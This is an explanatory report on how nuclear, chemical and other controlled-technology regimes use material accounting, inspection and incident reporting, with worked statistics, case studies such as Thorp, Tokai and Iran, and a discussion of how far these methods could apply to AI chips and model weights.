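# Accountability for controlled technologies: material accounting, inspection and incident reporting, and how far they apply to digital capabilities

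## What are controlled technologies, and how are their holders held to account?

Controlled technologies are materials, devices and information that governments restrict because a few people could do great harm with them. Plutonium is the best-known example. Others include the ingredients of nerve gas, cultures of anthrax, the keys to military ciphers and advanced computer chips. A ban is seldom practical, since power companies, chemical works and vaccine laboratories have legitimate uses for many of these things. Governments therefore allow selected holders to keep them, and hold them to account through bookkeeping, inspections and a duty to report losses. Lawmakers and researchers now want to know how far these long-established methods would work for artificial intelligence (AI), where the dangerous item may be a file.

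### One plant and its plutonium

Staff at a plant that recovers plutonium from spent reactor fuel measure what arrives and what leaves, and record each movement in a ledger. In most countries, figures from that ledger eventually reach the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which runs a system of checks called safeguards. The IAEA evaluator Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, defines safeguards as technical measures for verifying that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons, and reports that they apply in 192 states.

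The IAEA's guide to what states must report to it (2016) describes a safeguards officer at the plant who checks the accounting entries and sends reports to a national authority, which reviews them and submits them to the IAEA. Reports of changes in the stock are typically due within 30 days of the end of the month. The plant also takes a physical inventory from time to time to establish what is actually on the premises, and then has about 30 days to supply a balance for the period and a list of every batch.

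Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records and take their own measurements. They also seal containers and install cameras over storage areas to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or changed an item since an inspector last verified it.

If more than an agreed amount of plutonium goes missing, the state must send the IAEA a special report within 72 hours of discovering the loss. The report must include the circumstances, the cause, an estimate of the quantity lost and the steps the plant has taken to prevent another loss. The state may also have to send a special report if an IAEA seal breaks unexpectedly, even if no material is missing.

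A plant in the United States has far less time to report a loss or theft to its own regulator. *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), says that anyone licensed to hold a gram or more of plutonium must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one hour of discovering a loss or theft.

### Accounting, inspection and incident reporting

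Material accounting means keeping measured records of how much controlled material a holder has, receives, ships and loses, and checking them to find out whether any material is missing. The check is done by subtracting the physical inventory from the amount in the books, though measurement error makes this harder.

Inspection starts from a declaration, the holder's formal statement of what controlled items it has, where they are and what it does with them. An inspector then visits to check whether the declaration is true.

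Incident reporting is a holder's duty to tell an authority about the losses, thefts and accidents it knows of. The reporting trigger is the legal description of the events that must be reported. The NRC's *Subpart B—General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* exempts "inventory difference quantities", the gaps between recorded and actual stock, from the requirement to call within one hour. The exemption is sensible because plants that handle powders and liquids routinely find small gaps, but it also means that the first sign of a slow theft may not have to be reported within the hour.

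None of these mechanisms is worth much alone. Material accounts, for example, become out of date without inspections, as Iran shows. As a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iran has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. Inspections stopped in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed several of the sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board, puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, at 440.9 kg on the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest. A year later, the agency could not determine the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

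Iran also owed the agency a report on the damaged plants and the material in them. The IAEA reminded it in November 2025 but had received nothing by June 2026. Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". A duty to report gives the agency no information if the holder does not report. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the agency's board, says the IAEA therefore could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify.

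Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The declaration is therefore of little use to anyone outside Iran.

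Inspection without accounting records would be no more effective, because an inspector who finds forty drums in a store cannot tell whether there should be forty-one. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of two to three per location, so seals and cameras have to cover much of the time in between. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's 2025 totals as nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

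Even a willing holder can report only what it has noticed. At Thorp, a British plant that recovered uranium and plutonium from spent fuel, a pipe leaked radioactive liquid onto the floor of a shielded cell. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a case study of the accident, dates the start of the leak to at least eight months before 20 April 2005, when the operator learned of it and informed the regulator. By then 83,000 litres had escaped, containing about 160 kg of plutonium. According to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*, the leak came to light because accountancy calculations showed discrepancies between what had gone into the plant and what had come out. Material accounting thus detected a loss that incident reporting could not have, but it took at least eight months, by which time a thief would have been hard to catch.

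Material accounting, inspection and incident reporting work better together, and one case in the IAEA's guide involves all three. An operator had a soil-moisture gauge containing a plutonium source so small that the official entry for its loss came to 0.0 g. The gauge was hard to open, so for some time staff had checked at the annual inventory only that the gauge was there, not that the source was inside. One day before inspectors were due to verify the inventory, the operator found that the source was missing and told the national authority, and the state filed a special report. Because the earlier checks had not covered the source itself, nobody could say when it had gone missing.

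### Regimes that check states and regimes that check firms

Nuclear material has the most elaborate system of this kind, but other controlled technologies have their own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program registers laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. Governments keep accounts of the cryptographic keys that protect their secret communications. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, including AI chips, to certain buyers abroad.

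| Regime | Thing controlled | Who keeps the books | Who inspects | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Uranium, plutonium, thorium | Plant operators and a national authority | IAEA | IAEA, through the national authority |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals and their precursors | Chemical plants and a national authority | OPCW | OPCW, through the national authority |
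| US Federal Select Agent Program | Dangerous pathogens and toxins | Registered laboratories | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention; Department of Agriculture | The same two agencies |
| US accounting for cryptographic keys | Keys and cipher equipment | Custodians in each agency, military unit or contractor | Government auditors | Government security offices, including the National Security Agency |
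| US export controls | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, among other goods | Exporters | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | The same bureau |

The first two rows are treaty regimes, in which an international body checks states. The others are national regimes, in which a government checks firms, laboratories or its own offices. Both kinds may inspect similar buildings, but they guard against different threats. The NRC worries about a thief, a careless operator or a dishonest employee, and it has the legal power to fine a company or take away its licence. The IAEA has to allow for the possibility that the state itself is diverting the material. Its standard agreement requires each state to run its own system of accounting and control, and the agency verifies that system's findings.

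The agency also has much weaker means of enforcement. On 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Within three weeks the two attacking countries had bombed the plants and Iran's president had signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA's director general replied that no state may suspend such an agreement under any circumstances. That may well be legally correct, but the inspectors still did not enter the bombed sites.

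National and treaty regimes can both apply to a single plant, with the operator accountable to its government and the government to the IAEA. According to the eCFR's *Special reports*, US sites notified that they are subject to IAEA safeguards must immediately telephone the NRC if they lose nuclear material above the limits in their licences.

Export controls fit this division badly. The exporter is a firm subject to its own government's law, but the shipped goods are in another country, where the exporter's government generally needs permission to inspect them. The US controls on AI chips do not themselves provide a way to verify who is using a chip after the sale or to detect chips diverted through third countries, though Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they presuppose the ability to do both.

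### Digital capabilities

Chips are the most tangible of the digital capabilities that a government might want to control. The relevant chips are processors, sold individually, that do the arithmetic for large AI models. A workload is the computation that a set of chips is doing, such as training a model or answering users. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to a hosted model, so customers send requests over the network and get back answers but never hold the file. A government might also want to control attack software, meaning programs for breaking into or damaging other people's computers, whether or not it involves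 AI.

Controlled technologies differ most sharply in whether they can be copied. Chips and plutonium are rivalrous, meaning that only one holder can have a given chip or kilogram at a time, so a theft leaves the owner's stock short. A thief can copy model weights or attack software in full and leave the original in place, so the owner's records still match the stock.

Workloads and hosted access are hard to classify as rivalrous or non-rivalrous. A workload is an event, and once it ends, all that remains is its output and any recorded traces, such as electricity use or network traffic. A developer can count and close the accounts that provide hosted access, but a customer can share a password or pass on the answers. Some older regimes also cover non-rivalrous things. A pathogen can be grown from a few cells into any quantity, and a cryptographic key is a string of digits that can be copied.

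Much of the thinking about AI has started from the chips. Ansari gives the usual reasons for focusing on computing power, or "compute". Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run can be measured, though it is only a rough proxy for what the finished model can do. Plutonium appeals to regulators for much the same reasons. The European Union's AI Act already uses the operation count. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer then takes on extra duties, including reporting serious incidents.

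However, developers report their own training compute. Ansari reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026 and found that none had an independent technical means of verifying the reported figures, or of establishing that a developer had disclosed all the relevant training runs. Compared with nuclear material accounting, there are records and a duty to report, but no inspectors with instruments to check them.

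Inspectors could be added, but it is harder to say whether that would be enough, because the harm is usually done by a model or program, which can be copied. The question is which of the three mechanisms (material accounting, inspection and incident reporting) still work when the holder has a file, and whether, where they fail, a government can keep account of something the file depends on that can't be used by everyone at once.

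## How does a material balance show that something is missing?

Accountants look for a gap in the stock, so material accounting depends more than inspection or incident reporting on the controlled thing being rivalrous, meaning that taking it leaves less for the owner. At a nuclear plant, they close a material balance by subtracting the physical inventory from the amount in the books. It is hard to tell whether the difference means that someone has taken material, and in the largest plants one balance a year can miss the loss of enough plutonium for many bombs.

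### Closing the balance

The first step is to divide the plant into material balance areas. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), staff must be able to determine the quantity of material in every transfer across an area's boundary and measure the stock inside when necessary. Most plants are a single area. Large reprocessing and manufacturing plants often have several, which helps narrow down where a loss occurred.

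The state and the IAEA then agree on key measurement points, the places where the material is in a form that staff can measure, such as inlets, outlets and stores. Staff record the quantity and composition of each batch that enters or leaves. At the end of the period they take a physical inventory by measuring or estimating every batch on hand. This is also the opening inventory for the next period.

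Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the books and the physical inventory:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg. According to the books, 105 kg should be there, but staff find 103 kg. MUF is 100 + 50 − 45 − 103 = 2 kg. A negative MUF would mean that staff had found more than the books recorded.

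"Receipts" and "shipments" here mean all recorded increases and decreases. The IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) also counts measured waste and radioactive decay as decreases. Half of any quantity of plutonium-241, which is present in spent fuel, decays in about 14 years, so the measured amount in a store will gradually fall below the recorded amount if the records leave out decay.

Transfers between plants need a separate entry because the sender and the receiver may disagree about the amount. If the sender lists a drum at 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, the receiver books the sender's figure and records a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kg. A loss in transit therefore shows up in that entry and not in the receiver's MUF.

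When material consists of separate, identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure means there has been a mistake or an item is missing. Staff could account for AI chips this way by counting them and checking their serial numbers. The method would not detect a thief copying model weights, because the original file would still be there and MUF would still be zero.

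### Measurement error and the alarm threshold

Plants that process powders or liquids almost never get a MUF of exactly zero. Instruments drift, a small sample may not match the rest of the tank, and radiation counters give slightly different readings each time. Some material, called hold-up, also stays in pipes, filters and the corners of equipment. Operators mostly estimate it from models that are less accurate than ordinary measurements. The IAEA's handbook therefore treats MUF as an estimate of the quantity that "might have been available for diversion", not as a sign in itself that anyone has diverted it.

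Accountants judge a MUF by comparing it with its standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely MUF would vary from measurement error alone. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing is missing, MUF will lie within one σ of zero about two-thirds of the time and within two σ about 95% of the time.

When the errors in the four terms are independent, σ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose each figure in the example has a standard deviation of 1%. The four errors are then 1.00, 0.50, 0.45 and 1.03 kg, and

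σ = √(1.00² + 0.50² + 0.45² + 1.03²) ≈ 1.6 kg

With nothing missing, this plant would still show a shortfall of 2 kg or more about one year in ten.

The accountants also need a threshold above which they raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm 5% of the time, the threshold is 1.645σ, or 2.6 kg here, so the MUF of 2 kg does not trigger one. A thief who took exactly 2.6 kg would go undetected half the time, since error is as likely to lower the MUF as to raise it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to exceed the threshold by 1.645σ, for a total of 3.29σ, or 5.2 kg. A lower threshold would catch smaller losses but cause more false alarms.

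### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

Whether a loss of 5 kg matters depends on what somebody could make with it. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for manufacturing losses. The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built the facilities, tested the process and made all the non-nuclear components.

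| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
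| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The quantities and conversion times are from the current glossary. The timeliness goals, which say how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion, are from the 2001 edition, as quoted by Cochran (2005) in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA could allow itself more time in a state where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. When it presented the current edition, the IAEA (2022) noted that since the 2001 edition it had put more emphasis on each state's nuclear activities as a whole.

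Cochran, who wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thinks the official quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. The NRDC estimated that a highly capable designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from 1 kg of plutonium. Cochran was also puzzled that the agency allowed itself a month to detect the loss of metal that a state could turn into bomb parts in 7–10 days. He calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945, so the shorter figure is realistic. He thinks even a month is too little time for diplomatic pressure to stop a state that has already taken the material.

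### The large-plant problem

For a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes one balance a year, the glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1%, so σ is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A loss has to reach 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms. This calculation is simplified because it treats all the uncertainty as a percentage of throughput. Moving the alarm threshold does not change the result much.

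| Alarm threshold | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kg (1σ) | 16% | 18% | 212 kg |
| 132 kg (1.645σ) | 5% | 6% | 263 kg |
| 160 kg (2σ) | 2.3% | 2.9% | 292 kg |
| 240 kg (3σ) | 0.13% | 0.19% | 372 kg |

At every threshold, an alarm is almost as likely when nothing is missing as when enough plutonium for a bomb has gone.

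Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this criticism in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington. Lyman (2005) retraces the argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Miller applied the same IAEA formula to the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and got 246 kg. The agency had accepted that accountants could not detect the loss of 8 kg at such plants, and had set a looser target based on what their measurements could achieve. Miller thought the agency should be judged by the original 8 kg goal, partly because a demanding international standard would push governments to keep accounts good enough to deter thieves.

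Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, concluded fifteen years later that little had changed. By 1991 the IAEA had dropped the looser target from its published criteria. Some people saw that as a move to a stricter standard, but Lyman suspected that the agency wanted to hide an embarrassing number. He also noted that the expected uncertainty for reprocessing plants was still 1%, as it is in the current glossary. The unchanged figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agency set it in the 1970s as a level that plants should be able to reach in normal operation, and some may do better.

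### More frequent balances

Closing the balance every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. About 667 kg passes through the example plant in a month, so σ falls to 6.7 kg and the loss that accountants would detect 95% of the time falls to 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. However, if each of the twelve monthly tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a plant with no missing material has a 46% chance of at least one during the year. Reducing that annual chance to 5% requires a higher alarm threshold each month, which raises the detectable loss to about 28 kg.

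Theft is harder to detect when it is spread over many months. Someone who takes two-thirds of a kilogram a month has a significant quantity after a year, yet each month's loss is only a tenth of σ. Accountants can add the monthly MUFs together, but how much this helps depends on whether the measurement errors are random or systematic. Random errors differ from one measurement to the next and partly cancel out. If all the errors were random, σ for the twelve-month total would be 6.7 × √12 = 23 kg, and the detectable loss would be 76 kg. Systematic errors stay the same, as when a scale always reads 1% heavy, so repeating the measurement does not reduce them. If all the errors were systematic, σ for the year would be 80 kg, and the detectable loss would be 263 kg again. Real plants have both kinds of error. Operators can measure standards of known weight and correct for the bias they find, but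 some unknown bias remains.

The need to shut down also limits how often a large plant can take a physical inventory. Lyman estimates that each one takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment and resolving discrepancies. A plant that did this every month would be closed for nearly a quarter of the year.

Near-real-time accounting attempts to provide frequent balances without shutting down the plant. James Lovett, who had coordinated research on reprocessing safeguards for the IAEA, explained the method in Physics and Society (1990). At any moment, most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in buffer tanks between the stages of the process. Operators can measure the volume and concentration in those tanks every few days and estimate the rest from the concentration of the solution going in. Forty or fifty balances a year then allow a more powerful test for a change in the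 slope of the running total of MUF. A theft that starts partway through the year changes that slope, while a constant measurement bias leaves it steady.

Lovett cites an estimate that, even with 1% uncertainty, this method could give credible assurance that nobody had diverted more than 18 kg in a week or 24 kg in a year. He thought 0.3% was a reasonable guess at what good plants could achieve, which would lower the looser target for a conventional yearly balance from 250 kg to 75 kg. An uncertainty of 0.3% combined with near-real-time accounting should allow inspectors to reach the 8 kg goal, though he admitted that his extrapolation was not strictly correct. In the slope test, a steady theft that began when the plant opened would look much like a bias.

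Lovett agreed that safeguards at reprocessing plants were not effective in 1990, but blamed politics more than technology. The IAEA's inspectors wrote their own criteria for effectiveness to match their resources, so when budgets shrank the criteria became less demanding, and the agency could still report success every year. The disagreement was over whether the problem could be fixed, and Lovett thought that most of the necessary technology already existed.

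Defenders of safeguards can also point out that inspectors do not rely on the balance alone, so a thief would have to evade several kinds of checks at once. Seals and cameras make it harder to remove material unseen. Process monitoring, which records what happens in tanks and pipes while the plant runs, can reveal an unexplained transfer far too small to show up in a yearly MUF.

Lyman answers this with the example of Rokkasho, whose safeguards he regarded as the state of the art. Members of the team that developed them said the most important factor in their success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. The IAEA and the operator even shared an on-site laboratory. A state that wanted a bomb would not be so helpful. Moreover, none of the reports Lyman had seen claimed that the agency could meet its detection goals there. He is right that cooperation is a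 poor basis for safeguards, although a state that suddenly stopped cooperating would alert the inspectors by doing so.

### Tokai and Thorp

Two plants show what happens when a real MUF or shipper/receiver difference is too large to ignore.

The first is a plant at Tokai, in Japan, that made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Lyman reports that soon after it opened in 1988, staff noticed unusually large amounts of powder sticking to the equipment in its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which they handled plutonium. The plant's operator, PNC, worked with the Los Alamos laboratory on a detector to measure this hold-up in place, but its overall uncertainty was about 15%. By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities. Even if all of it was stuck in the equipment, a 15% uncertainty came to about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not use these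 measurements to rule out that somebody had taken enough for a bomb.

The agency wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, take out the powder and analyse it. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, cleaned out the old gloveboxes and installed new ones at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, which could still be more than one significant quantity.

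The Tokai case bears on how many false alarms a regime should accept. In the 1970s an IAEA advisory group recommended a detection probability of 90–95% with 5% false alarms. Lyman thinks this standard is too lax since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and points out that people now accept far more sensitive screening at airports. The comparison doesn't quite work, because guards can search a traveller in a few minutes, while PNC needed more than two years and $100 million to explain one discrepancy. If inspectors raised many more such alarms, operators would soon become unwilling to act on them.

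In January 2003 Japan admitted that a separate reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than its accountants estimated it had received in spent fuel. Such gaps are called shipper/receiver differences. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg of this to liquid waste, 29 kg to decay and 12 kg to the discarded metal casings of the fuel, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these figures so precisely, since plutonium in casings and waste is hard to measure.

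The second case is the leak discovered at Thorp in 2005. Lyman, writing a few months later, puts the leaked plutonium at 190 kg, compared with 160 kg in Engineering X's case study. Either figure is at least twenty significant quantities. The pipe that failed fed one of the two tanks in which the plant first measured its incoming plutonium, so the loss appeared as a shipper/receiver difference. The plant's safeguards department noticed the anomaly in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, and it took another month to establish the cause.

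Near-real-time accounting should have been much quicker. In 2001 the operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), and Euratom, the European safeguards inspectorate, jointly described the method as "fully operational" at Thorp. After the leak, BNFL said its accounting system provided overall balances and was not designed to track material closer to real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. Euratom was supposed to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month and apparently had its own access to process data, but he found no sign that its inspectors had noticed the leak any earlier. The accident shows that an operator and an inspectorate can both report that a method is running when it cannot find twenty bombs' worth of leaked plutonium, although one accident does not prove that the method can't work.

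### Honest books and false ones

At a plant that processes powders or liquids, somebody who removes plutonium can hide the loss in two ways. In the first, which the glossary calls "diversion into MUF", the thief lets the accounts show the shortfall and hopes that σ is large enough for it to pass as measurement error. Better measurements and more frequent balances make this harder. In the second, a dishonest operator lowers MUF by overstating entries that inspectors have not verified, such as the amount of plutonium discarded as waste.

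The second way is to leave the missing plutonium on the records. If staff report that a container still holds 5 kg when it holds 4 kg, the false figure goes into the closing inventory and the balance closes. No statistical test on the operator's numbers will find the missing kilogram, so an inspector has to measure the container.

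## How do inspectors check a declaration without checking everything?

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container in a store. They measure a few chosen at random, and seal or film many of the others so that they do not have to measure them at the next visit. This gives them a good chance of catching a large fraud with modest effort, as long as they can choose what to look at and come back later.

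### From the ledger to the container

IAEA inspectors usually begin by checking the plant's ledger and the state's reports against each other and against supporting documents such as shipping papers and weighing records. The operator also gives them a list of every item in the area, with its identity number, location and declared contents. This commits the operator to a figure for each item before anyone at the plant knows which ones the inspectors will measure.

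The inspectors then count the items, check the identity numbers and test a sample. An article on IAEA equipment, apparently published in the late 1990s in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, describes tests for three kinds of defect.

A gross defect is an item that is missing or a dummy. Inspectors can find one by counting items and looking for signs that they contain nuclear material. Spent fuel in a cooling pool, for example, makes the water around it glow, and an inspector standing above the pool can see the ultraviolet part of the glow through a special viewer. If the fuel is too old to glow brightly or the water is murky, the inspector lowers a detector into the pool to pick up the fuel's gamma rays.

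A partial defect is an item from which somebody has removed a substantial part of the material. The container still gives off radiation, so inspectors have to weigh it and measure its neutrons or gamma rays to detect the loss. These methods leave the contents intact and have an uncertainty of 1–10%.

A bias defect is a shortfall too small for those instruments to detect. Someone who takes a little material from each of many containers creates such defects. To find them, inspectors take small samples for chemical analysis in a laboratory, which typically has an uncertainty of 0.1–1%.

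### The sampling rule

Suppose that a store has N items, that the operator has falsified d of them, and that inspectors test n items chosen at random. The chance that a particular falsified item escapes the sample is 1 − n/N, so the chance that all d escape is approximately (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors are willing to accept a chance β of missing them all, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

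n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

If 50 of 1,000 items are falsified and β = 5%, then n ≈ 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/50)), or about 58 checks. Testing fewer than 6% of the items therefore gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one that is falsified.

The sample size depends mainly on the proportion of items falsified. In a store of 10,000 items, inspectors need to check only 60 if the operator has falsified 500, but about 580 if the operator has falsified 50.

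Inspectors do not know d, so they calculate it from the amount a cheat would need. For plutonium, that amount is the significant quantity, 8 kg. The table applies the rule to 1,000 containers of 2 kg each, with β = 5%.

| Amount taken from each falsified container | Containers falsified to get 8 kg | Containers to test | Test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 kg | 4 | 527 | Check that nuclear material is present |
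| 1 kg | 8 | 312 | Weighing and radiation measurement |
| 0.1 kg | 80 | 37 | Laboratory analysis |

A thief who takes a little from each container has to falsify more of them. Inspectors can then test fewer containers, but they need a more accurate method to detect the smaller losses. Since they cannot tell whether a thief would take a little from many containers or a lot from a few, they give many items a quick test and a few an accurate one. Sampling avoids almost no testing when one container holds enough for a bomb, because a thief then needs to falsify only one (d = 1), and under the rule inspectors have to test 950 of the 1,000.

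The rule also assumes that the test exposes every falsified item in the sample. If the test catches only half of them, the inspectors in the first example need about 116 checks instead of 58. The 95% applies only to frauds of the size they planned for. If the operator has falsified only one item out of 1,000, a sample of 58 has a 6% chance of including it.

### Unpredictable samples and short notice

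These calculations hold only if the operator can't predict the sample. An inspector who always tests the containers nearest the door will never find a falsified one at the back. Even with a random sample, an operator who learns the selection a day early can refill the chosen containers with material from the others. Inspectors therefore choose the items on the spot and keep them under seal or in sight until they have measured them. An operator with two plants might also use material from one to cover a shortage at the other, which is a reason to inspect both at the same time.

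An operator that knows when inspectors will visit can put everything in order beforehand and misuse the plant between visits. The IAEA's standard agreement generally requires a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours at the most sensitive plants, but lets the agency make some routine inspections with no notice.

At some fuel factories, the operator enters each day's receipts and shipments in an electronic mailbox and cannot alter them afterwards. Inspectors visit at random times to compare the entries with the material on site. The sampling rule for containers also works for weeks. If the operator makes false entries in ten weeks of the year, inspectors who visit in 13 weeks chosen at random have about a 95% chance of arriving during at least one of those ten. If they announced the same 13 visits well in advance, they might never catch a false entry.

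In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to Fordow, an underground enrichment plant in Iran, discovered that the operator had connected two groups of centrifuges in a substantially different way from what it had declared. With a week's notice, the operator could have changed the pipework back.

Surprise inspections have practical limits, because inspectors may need visas, escorts and safety briefings. Portable equipment helps. One radiation analyser described by Nuclear Engineering International weighed 680 grams and fitted into half a briefcase along with its detector and a palmtop computer.

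### Seals and cameras

After inspectors measure a container, they seal it to avoid measuring it again. At the next visit they check the seal. If it is intact and the container has no other opening, the earlier measurement is still valid. This continuity of knowledge is the main reason an agency with a few hundred inspectors can keep track of so much material.

Inspectors have to examine the container and the wire that holds it shut as well as the seal, since a thief might cut through the back of a box and leave the seal untouched. Some seals go back to the agency's headquarters for examination, and inspectors can read others on the spot. One electronic type sends light around a loop of optical fibre and records the time and length of every opening. The operator can attach or detach this type without an inspector present, provided that a camera records it.

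Cameras cover areas where staff have to move material too often for seals to be practical. Radiation sensors can count fuel as it leaves a reactor and can run on batteries for at least three months. Some equipment transmits its data to Vienna, with encryption to protect the operator's secrets and authentication to show that nobody has altered the pictures. These devices do not stop a theft. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the contents again, because the seal does not show what was taken.

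Seals and cameras also rely on the controlled item having to pass through an opening. A seal on a cabinet of AI chips could show that someone had opened the cabinet to remove a chip, but a thief can copy model weights over a network without opening it.

### Discrepancies and workload

Most discrepancies have ordinary causes, such as a transposed digit or a container on the wrong shelf. Inspectors recount the items, repeat the measurement and ask the operator for an explanation. If a seal is broken, they check the camera recordings. If they can't resolve the discrepancy, headquarters takes it up with the state, and the most serious cases go to the agency's board. Inspectors can't force the operator to answer, so the process can take years, as it did with the plutonium stuck in the gloveboxes at Tokai.

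The agency's workload has been fairly steady. Xinhua reports that in 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states (compared with more than 3,000 the year before), collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at more than 1,300 sites in 2023, an average of about 11 days per site.

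Inspection effort is very uneven, however. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, counted 37 IAEA inspections at just four facilities in its safeguards report for 2024. Inspectors need to visit a plant with separated plutonium often because of the one-month timeliness goal, but they may visit a small research laboratory once a year or less.

### Inspections of the chemical industry

The OPCW has a harder sampling problem than the IAEA because thousands of ordinary chemical plants could make something useful for a weapon, and most of them have never done so. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by the danger they pose and how widely industry uses them. Another category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

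| Category | Example | Plant must declare above | Routine inspection above | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 tonne a year for most precursors | 10 tonnes a year for most precursors | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a poison gas in the First World War | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |
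| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |

Schedule 1, which includes sarin and mustard gas themselves, has much tighter limits. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes do not have to declare their production. Inspectors can visit every declared facility.

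In 2019, before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections, 169 of them at plants in the "other" category. That category had roughly 4,000 plants liable to inspection, so the average plant would be inspected about once every 24 years at that rate. The OPCW uses a computer to choose plants in this category and in Schedule 3 by weighted random selection, and the Convention limits how many inspections any one country can receive in a year.

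If 40 of the 4,000 plants were breaking the rules and inspectors were equally likely to choose any plant, 169 visits would have about an 82% chance of reaching at least one offender. A single offending plant would have only a 4% chance of a visit. These inspections are also limited to 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend them, and the team might not recognise a violation in that time. Random inspection can therefore deter widespread cheating in the chemical industry but is a poor way to find one secret weapons plant among thousands of declared ones.

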